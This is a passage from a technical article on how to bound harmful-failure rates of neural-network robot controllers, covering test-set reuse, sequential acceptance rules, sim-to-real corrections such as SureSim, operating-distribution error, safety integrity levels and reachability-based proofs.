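O'Brien and colleagues write that safety functions "guarantee a degree of safety for a network". The retest supports a statistical bound on the harmful-failure rate for this simulator, this noise level and uniformly drawn scenarios. It does not show that any particular run is safe, since seven runs ended in a collision with the cap in place. The cap changes one number that the network receives, and the network still chooses every move. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) likewise states that a probabilistic guarantee limits how often violations occur over a distribution and need not cover the worst case.

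The worst case matters to a buyer whose obstacles are all fast. If all seven collisions had speeds above 9 inches per second and goals above the cap, they came from a region that makes up 2.4 percent of the domain. The collision rate there would be about 0.3 percent, or about 40 times the overall rate.

A rule more like the relief valve would hold the robot at 20 inches until the obstacle had passed. The obstacle's lower edge is at 25 inches, so this rule would prevent every collision as long as the sensors reported the obstacle's position correctly. However, the robot would fail its task whenever the goal lay beyond 20 inches and the obstacle took too long to pass.

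### Why the retest needed new scenarios

Suppose a developer stores the 5,470 scenarios that ended in a collision and makes the robot stay at 0 only in those. A retest on the old scenarios would show no harmful failures. In new scenarios the harmful-failure rate would still be 5.47 percent, because a random scenario almost never matches a stored one.

A rule with a single threshold is much less prone to this. If the safety function simply refused every goal of 38.47 inches or more, the old scenarios would again show no harm, by construction. A new collision of the original network has a 1 in 5,471 chance of having a lower goal than all 5,470 old ones, so the true rate would average about 0.001 percent. (Refusing those goals would also turn 23 percent of scenarios into task failures.)

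The original data give less support to the cap that O'Brien and colleagues chose. With this cap, the network receives a goal of 37.97 inches in 24 percent of scenarios, or about 24,000 runs of the retest. Only about 1,000 of the original runs had goals in the half inch between the cap and the boundary, and those runs were also collision-free by construction.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says that once a developer has seen the results from a test set, it is no longer a true test set in the strictest sense. It recommends keeping several test sets and using each one only for development after its round of testing. With a simulated robot, new scenarios require only computing time. Testers have more reason to reuse old cases when each new one requires a physical run or a person to label an image.

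### Several rounds of fixing and testing

The error introduced by reusing test cases depends on how much the developer learns from each result. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), if a developer chooses $k$ models without seeing any results on $n$ test cases, the errors in their measured rates are on the order of $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. If each model can depend on earlier results, the bias can reach the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 100 models and 10,000 cases, these are about 2 and 10 percentage points.

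In practice the damage is often smaller. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) describes a test set of 50,000 items on which researchers had reported hundreds of results, yet the best models still did well on newly collected data. One explanation is that the models resemble each other. This gives only limited reassurance about harmful failures, because repairing listed failures one by one is closer to the stored-scenario example than to tuning overall accuracy.

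Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, limit the leak by giving the developer only a pass or a fail. After $H$ rounds there are at most $2^H$ possible histories of results, and the test set has to be large enough for all of them:

$$N = \frac{H\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error and $\delta$ the chance of exceeding it. For an error of one percentage point and $\delta = 0.0001$, the requirements are:

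| Use of the test set | Test cases |
|---|---|
| One model | 46,052 |
| 32 models, developer sees no results | 63,381 |
| 32 models, developer sees pass or fail each time | 156,956 |
| 32 models, a new set for each | about 2 million |

The second figure is also enough if the tester replaces the set as soon as a model passes. Until then every result is a fail, so the history of results the developer has seen can take only 32 forms. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an alternative, an algorithm that can check many models chosen in light of earlier results and provably avoids overfitting.

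Using new scenarios in every round prevents overfitting, but a bad controller still gets repeated chances to pass by luck. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses a nuclear reactor's protection software, which had to handle 4,603 simulated demands without a failure to show with 99 percent confidence that it failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000. One proposal was to repeat this test after each failure and repair. But software that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands has a 1 percent chance of passing each time, so it would eventually pass even if nobody repaired it.

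Littlewood and Wright instead count every demand since testing began. One failure raises the required total to about 6,635, so the repaired software needs another 5,635 demands without failure if the failure came on the 1,000th demand, or 2,033 if it came on the 4,602nd. This method doesn't assume that the repair made the software more reliable, but it does assume that the repair introduced no new fault. That is fairly plausible for the capped robot, whose behaviour is unchanged for the 76 percent of goals below the cap. A retrained network may behave differently for any goal, so the earlier network's failure-free runs are much weaker evidence.

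A tester can also discard the old runs and make each new test longer. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) gives a rule for this. To accept a controller in round $k$, with a failure limit $\eta$ and an overall error chance $\delta$, the tester requires

$$M_k = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{\pi^2k^2}{6\delta}$$

new runs without a failure. With both values at 1 percent, that is 511 runs in the first round, 971 in the tenth and 1,432 in the hundredth. The chance of ever accepting a controller that exceeds the limit then stays below 1 percent, however many rounds there are.

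### Running both versions on the same scenarios

O'Brien and colleagues compared two separate samples. For a drop from 5.47 to 0.007 percent this was enough, but small changes call for a paired comparison, in which both versions run in the same new scenarios. Let $a$ be the probability that only the new version fails and $b$ the probability that only the old one does. The difference between their failure rates is $a - b$, and its standard error is

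$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{N}}.$$

When both versions run on the same scenarios, only those in which exactly one version fails add to the standard error of the difference. Suppose a small adjustment to the cap lowers the task-failure rate from 4.81 to 4.71 percent and causes no new failures. With two separate samples of 100,000 runs, the standard error is 0.095 percentage points, so the improvement could not be distinguished from sampling noise. With 100,000 pairs, it is 0.010 points, a tenth of the improvement. Pairing reduces the standard error very little if the two versions fail in unrelated scenarios.

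Testing the controller with and without the safety function in the same scenarios also reveals faults that the safety function introduces. The published figures don't show whether the original network would have avoided any of the seven remaining collisions, but running it in those seven scenarios with the same noise would.

*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) searched for ways to reduce the messages between simulated warehouse robots, fixed its list of candidates, and then ran each candidate and a full-communication reference in the same 3,000 new scenarios per condition. It computed separate exact bounds on the gains and losses, corrected for the number of candidates. In the largest condition, one candidate used 0.544 percent of the full-communication traffic, and the bounds put its success rate within five percentage points of the reference's.

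### Alternating training and testing

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, make repair and retesting part of the training:

1. From a simplified linear model of the machine, they calculate an ellipsoid of starting states that a simple controller can provably keep safe, if the model is right.
2. They train a network on a small set of scenarios from this region. The training method, an evolution strategy, tries random changes to the weights and moves them in the direction that scores better.
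3. They run the network in new random scenarios. Any scenario that breaks a safety limit or scores below the promised minimum joins the training set. Training resumes, and the check starts again from scratch.
4. When a check finds no failure, they stretch the ellipsoid along one axis and repeat. If no network passes in the larger region, they return to the last one that worked and try another axis.

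With at least 99 percent confidence, no more than 1 percent of scenarios lead to a violation or a low score for the final network. This guarantee covers runs of a fixed length that start from states drawn uniformly from the final region and are subject to the simulated disturbances.

Every check uses the same confidence level, so the chance of a wrong pass adds up over the rounds, though the effect is probably small. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026), the source of this train-and-check loop, requires well over 1,000 clean runs in a row. A network that fails 1 percent of the time has only a 0.004 percent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, so even over 200 attempts the total chance of a wrong pass would stay below 1 percent. The 1 percent limit on the failure rate is loose, about 70 times the upper limit for the capped robot.

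In simulation, the verified region grew to 6.14 times its original size for a cart that balances a pole and to 224 times for a four-rotor drone. If these figures are volumes, both regions grew by about 57 percent along the average axis, because the cart has four state variables and the drone has twelve. Four networks trained by standard reinforcement learning methods all failed the check, even in the original regions, with violation rates from 2.55 to 47.62 percent.

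Curcio and colleagues compared their networks with the simple linear controller on hardware, with and without a powerful fan blowing at the machine. The network trained with added noise brought the cart to rest within 58 to 86 control steps, under two seconds, while the linear controller usually took more than 900. Both networks completed the drone course in the fan's wind, but the linear controller failed to fly the drone. These experiments measured speed and accuracy over a handful of runs, far too few to estimate a failure rate.

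They also tried networks from the first stage of training, which had passed the check for the original, smaller region. The network trained without noise could not keep the pole balanced, and neither of the drone networks finished its course in a more detailed simulator.

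## From simulated rates to rates in real operation

The 2019 robot with its safety function hit the obstacle in 0.007 percent of runs. Every run took place in a simulator, and O'Brien and colleagues drew the scenarios uniformly from a domain they had chosen. A robot in real operation could do worse if the simulator behaves differently from the world, if the assumed operating distribution is wrong, or if real scenarios fall outside the domain. Running more simulations would not reduce any of these errors.

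A simple bound adds them up. Let $p_{\text{sim}}$ be the harmful-failure rate in the simulator under the assumed operating distribution $\hat o$, and $p_{\text{real}}$ the rate in actual use. Then

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + \alpha + \mathrm{TV}(o, \hat o) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest amount by which the real rate could exceed the simulated rate for the same mix of scenarios, $\mathrm{TV}(o, \hat o)$ is the total variation distance between the true operating distribution $o$ and the assumed one, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a real scenario lies outside the domain. A confidence interval from simulated runs covers only $p_{\text{sim}}$. For the robot, the interval's upper limit is 0.014 percent, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in any other term would be about seven times that limit.

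### A simulator that behaves unlike the world

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) shows how to account for the difference between simulated and real failure rates in the confidence interval. If the tester assumes that the real rate is at most $\alpha$ above the simulated one, the upper limit for the real rate is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit plus $\alpha$.

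Leaving $\alpha$ out can make the actual confidence much lower than the stated level. Suppose the robot's real collision rate were 0.014 percent, twice the simulated rate. By the formula of Vincent and colleagues, a 95 percent upper limit from 100,000 simulated runs would then be at or above the real rate in only about 40 percent of repeated tests. With a million runs, it would almost never be, because the limit approaches the simulated rate as the number of runs grows.

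They checked the correction on a simulated walking robot by changing the spread of its starting states. The corrected limit held with its stated confidence whenever the change stayed within the assumed $\alpha$. But that check also used a simulation in place of reality, and they acknowledge that choosing $\alpha$ may be difficult.

Comparing movements step by step does not determine $\alpha$. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds, with a stated probability, the difference between the motion a mathematical model predicts and the motion a simulator produces, over all states of the machine. Even with such a bound for the real machine, small differences can build up over a run, and a few millimetres can turn a near miss into a collision.

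A high correlation between simulated and real success rates does not show that the simulated rates are accurate either. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested six robot controllers in the same 90 real sessions and predicted their success rates from generated video, with a correlation of 0.983. This shows that the simulator distinguishes good controllers from bad ones. But the correlation would be 1 even if every controller failed exactly half as often in the simulator as in reality.

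### Why a uniform distribution is not a forecast

A uniform distribution is a sensible choice for a test because it covers the domain evenly and suits later reweighting. But which distribution counts as uniform depends on how the tester measures each variable, so it isn't a neutral forecast of how people will use the machine, even if the tester knows nothing about that use. If the tester draws $u = g(v)$ uniformly, where $g$ always rises or always falls with $v$, the density of $v$ is proportional to $|g'(v)|$, which is constant only if $g$ is a straight line.

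The robot's task failures all occurred at obstacle speeds of 0.80 inches per second or less, where about 52 percent of runs failed. If that share stays the same, the overall task-failure rate depends heavily on the scale:

| Quantity drawn uniformly | Scenarios with slow obstacles | Task-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, from 0 to 10 inches per second | 8% | 4.2% |
| Kinetic energy, over the same speeds | 0.64% | 0.3% |
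| Logarithm of speed, from 0.1 to 10 inches per second | 45% | 24% |

Every row uses the same robot and obstacle, and almost the same domain (the last row leaves out speeds below 0.1). Each figure is a forecast for a real workshop only if the obstacles there follow the distribution used to compute it.

### Estimating the operating distribution

When existing statistics such as weather records are not enough, testers can record scenarios without running the controller. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) used 86,848 recorded scenes from German roads, the kind of data a company could collect with human drivers. For a robot that stacks blocks, they laid out the blocks 200 times and photographed them without letting the robot move.

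Records of human behaviour can still misrepresent the scenarios a controller will face. A driver who avoids tight gaps leaves few of them in the log, but a parking controller might accept every gap that is theoretically long enough.

The total variation distance measures how wrong an estimated distribution is:

$$\mathrm{TV}(o, \hat o) = \frac{1}{2}\int |o(x) - \hat o(x)|\,dx.$$

The total variation distance between the tester's distribution of scenarios and the true one is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of scenarios. The probability of harm in a scenario lies between 0 and 1, so using the wrong distribution changes the harmful-failure rate by at most this distance. Suppose the tester expects 10 percent of gaps to be shorter than 5.5 metres, the true share is 15 percent, and the forecast is otherwise right. The distance is then 5 percentage points.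 A car that always scrapes in those gaps and nowhere else will scrape in 15 percent of attempts instead of 10, so the error equals the bound.

The error is usually much smaller than the bound. The distance between the robot's uniform test and its operating condition with goals from 30 to 50 inches is 60 points, but the harmful-failure rate rises by about 8 points. Random errors in a log also tend to cancel out. If a tester sorts 10,000 logged scenarios into 1,000 equally likely cells, the estimated distribution will typically be about 13 points from the true one, but at a harmful-failure rate of 5.47 percent, the resulting standard error in the predicted rate is at most 0.23 points.

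Rare harm is harder to estimate. A kind of scenario that never appears among 1,000 independently logged ones could still make up as much as 0.3 percent of operation, at 95 percent confidence. If the controller always causes harm in such scenarios, the real harmful-failure rate could be more than 40 times the robot's 0.007 percent.

### Dependence between variables

A tester with separate records for each variable may estimate each distribution separately and multiply them. O'Brien and colleagues specified the distributions of obstacle speed and goal separately for all four of their operating conditions. Multiplying assumes that the variables are independent, as they were in that simulation. In a real workshop, the long reaches might all belong to one job on a fast production line, which would make goal and obstacle speed dependent.

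If condition $A$ has probability $a$ and condition $B$ has probability $b$, the probability of both together can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\, a + b - 1) \le P(A \text{ and } B) \le \min(a, b).$$

The robot's seven remaining collisions occurred when the speed and the goal were both at their highest. In the test, 10 percent of scenarios had speeds above 9 inches per second and 24 percent had goals above the cap, so 2.4 percent had both. A workshop where speeds and goals were each distributed as in the test could have both in anywhere from 0 to 10 percent of its scenarios. If the collision rate in those scenarios stayed the same, the overall rate could be as low as 0 or as high as 0.029 percent, four times the measured figure. Separate records of speed and goal would look identical in every case, so the tester has to log complete scenarios to tell the cases apart.

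### Scenarios outside the domain

If a share $\varepsilon$ of real scenarios lies outside the domain, the harmful-failure rate is

$$p_{\text{real}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}} + \varepsilon\,p_{\text{out}} \le p_{\text{in}} + \varepsilon,$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the rates inside and outside it. The tests give no direct evidence about $p_{\text{out}}$, so the bound allows for harm every time. If one scenario in 1,000 lies outside, this adds up to 0.1 percentage points.

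A machine can reduce this risk by checking whether it is still inside the domain. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driver-assistance system for freeways in daylight and good weather, which could use satellite positioning to check the road and cameras to check for fog. If the check misses a share $m$ of departures and the machine stops safely in the rest, the added term falls from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon m$. With 1 percent of driving outside the domain and 5 percent of departures missed, the term is still 0.05 percentage points, seven times the robot's entire harmful-failure rate. Fog may also blind both the controller and the check if they depend on the same cameras.

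Situations that were absent from training can also arise inside the domain. The National Academies call such settings open worlds. For example, a car on a permitted road in good weather may meet a kind of vehicle that did not exist when the car's makers trained it. The scenario variables do not describe such a vehicle, so the log may show nothing unusual. The National Academies conclude that detecting novelty and departures from the domain depends on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment.

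More ordinary omissions cause the same problem. Suppose the simulator always uses one value for floor friction, while friction on real floors varies continuously. If the tester counts friction as part of the scenario, the total variation distance between simulation and reality is 1, and the bound is useless. The tester can vary friction in the simulator, but only if they know it matters. Physical trials where the machine will work include such variation automatically.

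### Pairing real trials with simulations

Physical trials are slow, so Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine a few of them with many simulations. Their method, SureSim, works as follows:

1. Draw $n + N$ real scenarios at random from the operating distribution, for instance objects and their positions on a table.
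2. Build a simulated copy of each scenario and run the controller in it.
3. Choose $n$ of the scenarios at random and run the physical robot in those as well.
4. Average all the simulated scores, then add the average difference between the real and simulated scores in the $n$ pairs.

If $Y_i$ is the real score in scenario $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

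For example, suppose a controller succeeds in 92 percent of 2,000 simulated scenarios. The tester also runs the real robot in 60 of these scenarios, and it succeeds in 80 percent of them, compared with 90 percent in simulation. The simulator overstates success by 10 points in those 60 scenarios, so the estimate of real success is 92 − 10 = 82 percent. This is the same correction as for a learned failure predictor, with the simulator as the predictor, so the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the simulator is.

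To get an interval that is valid for small samples, Badithela and colleagues use a method based on imaginary bets. For each candidate value $m$ of the true average, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against $m$ before each result. If the stake is $\lambda_t$ and the result is $y_t$, the wealth becomes

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\big(1 + \lambda_t(y_t - m)\big).$$

If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The method therefore rules out every $m$ for which the wealth reaches 20, and the remaining values form a 95 percent interval.

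### How many real trials pairing saves

Badithela and colleagues tested two controllers on a physical robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate. The other was $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot model that they had trained further on seven objects. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. For the simulation, they made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and averaged the simulated score over small changes in the object's position.

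Each analysis used 60 paired evaluations and 90 percent confidence. The results depended on how closely the simulated and real scores agreed from one scenario to the next:

| Controller | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato controller | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| $\pi_0$, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
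| $\pi_0$, three positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato controller, 700 additional simulations reduced the average width of the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Further simulations can narrow it only slightly, because once $N$ is large, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 60 differences. Only more real trials or a better simulator can reduce that uncertainty.

The correlation was weak in the last row. The real robot's average score was 0.98 in those three positions, so its scores hardly varied, and the simulator's occasional failures were unrelated to the real ones. Subtracting the simulated scores doubled the variance. The interval was still valid, but no narrower than one from the real trials alone.

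In general, pairing helps only if the differences vary less than the real scores do. Let $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ be the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and $\rho$ their correlation. With unlimited simulations, pairing reduces the variance when

$$\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f < \sigma_Y^2, \quad\text{or}\quad \rho > \frac{\sigma_f}{2\sigma_Y}.$$

If both kinds of score vary equally, the correlation has to exceed 0.5. A tester can therefore check the correlation on a small set of pairs before running a large number of simulations.

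The guarantee requires the additional simulated scenarios to come from the same distribution as the paired ones. The experiment does not meet this requirement, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. Badithela and colleagues took the extra objects from a library and removed those unlike any real object in their set. For $\pi_0$ in four positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects but 0.772 on the library objects. This difference alone lowers the estimate of real performance by nearly 0.05.

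### Other ways to combine real and simulated data

A tester can limit the harm from a poor simulator by multiplying the simulated scores by a factor. With the best factor and unlimited simulations, the variance of the estimate falls by a share of $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real scores. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the real trials and one of 0.9 saves 81 percent, while one of 0 saves none but doesn't increase the variance. *Sim2Val* (2025) applied this method to real driving data with correlations above 0.9. At intersections, 138 paired episodes gave as narrow an interval for the average closest distance to another vehicle as 807 real episodes would have given alone. The method's intervals have no coverage guarantee for small samples. In simulations by Badithela and colleagues, they covered the true average less often as the number of additional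 simulations grew.

Exact pairs are not always possible, since the tester may not know the precise position of every object. Luo and colleagues instead train a network to predict the real score from a description of the scenario, using data that can come from simulations, earlier versions of the controller or tests in another country. The tester applies the network to many recorded scenarios and corrects its average error with a few real trials. For a driving controller evaluated in Germany, adding earlier results from the United States reduced the variance by 15 to 20 percent. The American results only train the network, so the scenarios used in the estimate itself must still come from German roads. In a test where simulation stood in for real driving, results from five earlier versions of a driving controller helped reduce the variance for the sixth by 38.4 percent. The intervals are approximate.

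*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators to decide how much weight each real trial gets in the average. The weighted average can be more accurate than the ordinary one, but only when the reduction in variance outweighs the bias that unequal weights can introduce.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses the idea to construct confidence intervals. Many simulators each supply a predicted average and variance, and the method gives more weight to those that fit the real results so far. The predictions set the gambler's stakes, but only real results change the gambler's wealth, so bad simulators widen the interval without making it invalid. The tester may stop at any time. On synthetic data and tests of three physical robots, the intervals were on average 51.6 percent narrower than those of other methods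 with a coverage guarantee. The comparison did not include SureSim. With ten or fewer trials, the intervals were only about 10 percent narrower.

### Rare harm still takes many real trials

These methods work best for average scores and ordinary success rates. Suppose a robot completes $t$ real trials without harm. Each harmless trial can multiply the gambler's wealth by at most $1/(1-m)$, because a larger stake could lose more than the gambler has. To rule out a harmful-failure rate of $m$, the wealth has to reach 20, so $(1-m)^t$ can be at most 0.05. A harmless test without a simulator has to meet the same condition, so the upper limit is again about $3/t$. This limit applies to every method that stays valid however bad the simulator is, since a useless simulator could show no harm in a billion runs. After 60 harmless real trials, the harmful-failure rate could still be 4.9 percent. Showing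 that it is below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 harmless real trials, or 35 days of continuous operation at 100 seconds each. To claim less harm with fewer real trials, a tester has to assume a limit on the simulator's error.

### From harm per run to harm per hour

Safety standards often state limits per hour. If a machine makes $r$ runs per hour and each ends in harm with probability $p$, the expected number of harmful failures per hour is $rp$. The simulated robot's runs last 100 seconds, so back-to-back operation gives 36 per hour:

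$$36 \times 0.00007 \approx 0.0025.$$

That is one harmful failure in about 400 hours. The 95 percent interval for the rate per run corresponds to 0.0010 to 0.0052 harmful failures per hour. A robot that makes ten runs an hour would cause harm about once in 1,400 hours. If it started a new task every 20 seconds and the risk per task stayed the same, it would cause harm about once in 80 hours.

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions. According to Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, SIL 1 corresponds to between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour when a function has to act more than once a year. Each higher level lowers both limits by a factor of ten. The robot's 0.0025 is about 250 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

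For functions that have to act no more than once a year, the standard instead uses the probability of failure per demand, with a SIL 4 band from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$. The robot's 0.007 percent per run is $7 \times 10^{-5}$, so someone who used the per-demand table by mistake would place the robot at SIL 4, the strictest level. The hourly table applies because the robot collides in 5.47 percent of runs without the cap, which means the cap has to prevent a collision about twice an hour.

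To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate of harmful failures is below $10^{-5}$ per hour, a tester needs about 300,000 hours without one, or 10.8 million runs of 100 seconds. A fast simulator could complete that many runs. But unless the tester can justify a very small limit on the simulator's error, the real robot would also have to operate for 300,000 hours without a harmful failure, which is about 34 years of continuous operation.

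### Why the hourly figure is not a safety integrity level

A SIL applies to a safety function, such as the cap on the goal, so even a rate below $10^{-5}$ per hour would not give the robot one. A risk analysis determines which level the function needs. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that for a function in frequent use, the rate of dangerous failures must be low enough to make the risk tolerable. The function may need a high SIL if the robot can crush a hand, or none if it can only bump a cardboard box.

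The failure rate must also cover all the equipment that carries out the function. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* describes adding up the hourly failure rates of every component in the chain. For a physical robot, these components would include the sensor that reports the goal, the computer that applies the cap and the motors that carry out the movement. The 2019 simulation added noise to the sensor readings but did not include broken sensors, crashed computers or jammed motors.

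A low failure rate is only one of the requirements. ABB explains that the function must also meet limits on its hardware architecture, including how many faults it can tolerate and what share of its failures are safe. It must also have sufficient "systematic capability", which depends on how engineers designed and built it. A sensor with no backup could therefore fall short of a level even if its measured failure rate were low enough.

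## Sampled rates compared with proofs over a region

After 1,000 runs without harm, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.3 percent of scenarios drawn the same way end in harm. This is a claim about an average. A proof instead makes a claim about every scenario in a region $R$ of a mathematical model:

$$h(x) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in R.$$

If this holds, the harmful-failure rate in the model is 0 under any operating distribution that stays inside $R$, so nobody has to estimate that distribution. The claim also has no confidence level, because it does not depend on a random sample of scenarios.

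### A low average with a certain failure

Suppose the parking car always hits its neighbour when the gap is between 6.00 and 6.03 metres, the slope is between 4.0 and 4.1 percent, and the car has to finish between 20.0 and 20.3 centimetres from the kerb. If each band is 1 percent of its variable's range, the region where all three conditions hold is one millionth of the domain. A test of 100,000 uniform runs has a 90 percent chance of missing this region. The tester would then correctly report that the harmful-failure rate is below 0.003 percent, but a driver whose own parking bay meets these conditions would hit the neighbour's car every time they parked there.

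A sampled rate also stops being a guide when something selects scenarios according to how the controller behaves in them. An adversary who discovers the bad combination can set it up and cause a collision every time. A feedback loop can have the same effect unintentionally. For example, if an app sends cars to whichever bay is free, and drivers who have had a scrape in the bad bay avoid it, that bay will usually be free and the app will keep sending new cars there.

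Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, compared sampled rates with proofs over a region on small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. At 133 points along an urban road, they took one image in clear conditions and another in fog, at night or in low sun, then blended the two at strengths from 0 (clear) to 1 (full disturbance). They calculated how far the steering could change at any strength in that range, averaged the change along the road, and compared it with the steady steering error that would take the car out of its lane.

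For a network trained only in clear conditions, the average error was 69 percent of the limit in full fog and 37 percent in full low sun. At intermediate strengths of 0.41 and 0.60, it rose to 101 and 187 percent. A tester who calculated the error only at full strength would have approved the network in both conditions. (The car also left its lane on every lap in full fog and full low sun, so the averaged limit missed failures there too.)

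Another network, trained in all four conditions, completed every lap, and no single strength of fog or darkness took it past the limit. But when the strength could differ at each of the 133 points, the worst combination reached 118 percent of the limit in fog and 121 percent at night. Real fog is unlikely to vary that way, so the completed laps are better evidence about ordinary driving, but the worst combination matters if someone can tamper with the images.

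Testing ten strengths at each point takes only 1,330 images, because the criterion is an average and a tester can look for the worst strength at each point separately. Ghalan and colleagues overstate the advantage of their calculation, which takes a few minutes on one graphics processor, by comparing it with testing all $10^{133}$ combinations of those strengths. The proof's advantage is that it also covers all the strengths between the ten.

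### Reachability analysis

The steering calculation uses a fixed set of images, but a controller's actions change what it observes next, so a proof about a whole run has to follow the machine through time. Reachability analysis does this by tracking sets of states. A state consists of the quantities that determine what happens next, such as position and speed.

Calculating the exact set of reachable states is generally intractable when a neural network controls the machine, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains. Tools therefore calculate a larger set that is certain to contain it:

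1. Choose a set of starting states, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each variable.
2. Calculate limits on the controller's output that hold for every state in the box.
3. Combine these limits with the equations of motion to get a new box, which contains every state the machine could be in one step later.
4. Check whether the new box overlaps any state that counts as harm.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new box until the end of the run.

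If no box contains a harmful state, no run from the starting set causes harm in the model. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between steps 2 and 3 in the same way for machines that keep moving between control decisions. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also requires every run to reach its goal, so proving the full condition rules out task failures as well as harm.

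Proofs over a region also allow for disturbances, but only within a stated set. The noise in the 2019 robot experiment is normally distributed, so an error of any size is possible. A proof could cover errors of up to five standard deviations and count anything larger as harm. If the simulator redraws the errors in three quantities every second for 100 seconds, the chance that at least one exceeds five standard deviations is about 0.017 percent. That alone is more than twice the 0.007 percent harmful-failure rate measured with the safety function. Extending the proof to six standard deviations would reduce the chance of an error outside its limit to about 0.00006 percent, but the boxes would be larger.

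### Why some regions stay undecided

A box that is larger than the true set can include harmful states even when no run reaches one. Suppose a car is 1 to 2 metres from a wall, and at every step its controller drives it half the remaining distance. After one step the car is 0.5 to 1 metre away, and it never touches the wall. A crude analysis bounds the movement at 0.5 to 1 metre but does not track which movement belongs to which starting position. It therefore allows for a car that starts 1 metre away and moves 1 metre, so the new box includes contact with the wall.

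The starting region is then undecided: the analysis has neither proved it safe nor found a collision. Splitting it can help. For cars that start 1 to 1.5 metres away, the largest movement is 0.75 metres, so the smallest remaining distance is 0.25 metres. For the other half it is 0.5 metres. Both halves are safe for one step, but each further step begins with a box that is already too large, so the error grows. If the tester splits the starting range into equal pieces, a proof needs this many:

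| Steps | Pieces needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 10 | 29,525 |

This example has only one variable. With several, the number of pieces can multiply from one variable to the next.

Better tools track how the controller's output depends on the state. In this example, the position minus half the position is exactly half the position, so no splitting is needed. A neural network's output is rarely linear, so tools enclose it between two linear functions, and the range between them includes some values the network never outputs.

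Larger networks also take more computation to analyze. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If a unit's input could be either positive or negative for states in the box, an exact analysis has to consider both cases, and $k$ such units can produce up to $2^k$ combinations. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the number of these undecided units depends on the size of the starting set, the size of the network and the number of time steps. The controller acts at every step, so a network with 100 units contributes 2,000 units to the analysis of a 20-step run. Replacing the two cases with a single looser enclosure saves computing time but makes the boxes larger.

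Akinwande and colleagues call scalability the central obstacle, because leading tools cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of practical autonomous machines. Their method starts with loose limits and splits only where necessary, by dividing the range of a state variable or fixing the sign of a unit's input. It examines many of the pieces in parallel on a graphics processor.

### Upper bounds for regions of starting states

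Some machines behave randomly even from a known starting state, so a proof can at most give an upper bound on the probability of failure. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculated such bounds for controllers whose commands are sometimes carried out incorrectly. In their experiments, the machine had a 20 percent chance of carrying out each command twice.

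For a single starting state, a computer can add up the probabilities of the fault patterns that lead to failure, because seven steps allow only 128 patterns. A region contains infinitely many starting states, so they can't be checked one by one. Bacci and Parker divide the region into boxes and split each box until the network chooses the same action throughout each piece. They then calculate where each piece could go with and without the fault, and repeat. They count any box that touches a failure state as a failure. This produces a finite set of boxes linked by probabilities, and the highest failure probability in it is an upper bound for every starting state in the region. They then split the worst starting regions further to lower their bounds.

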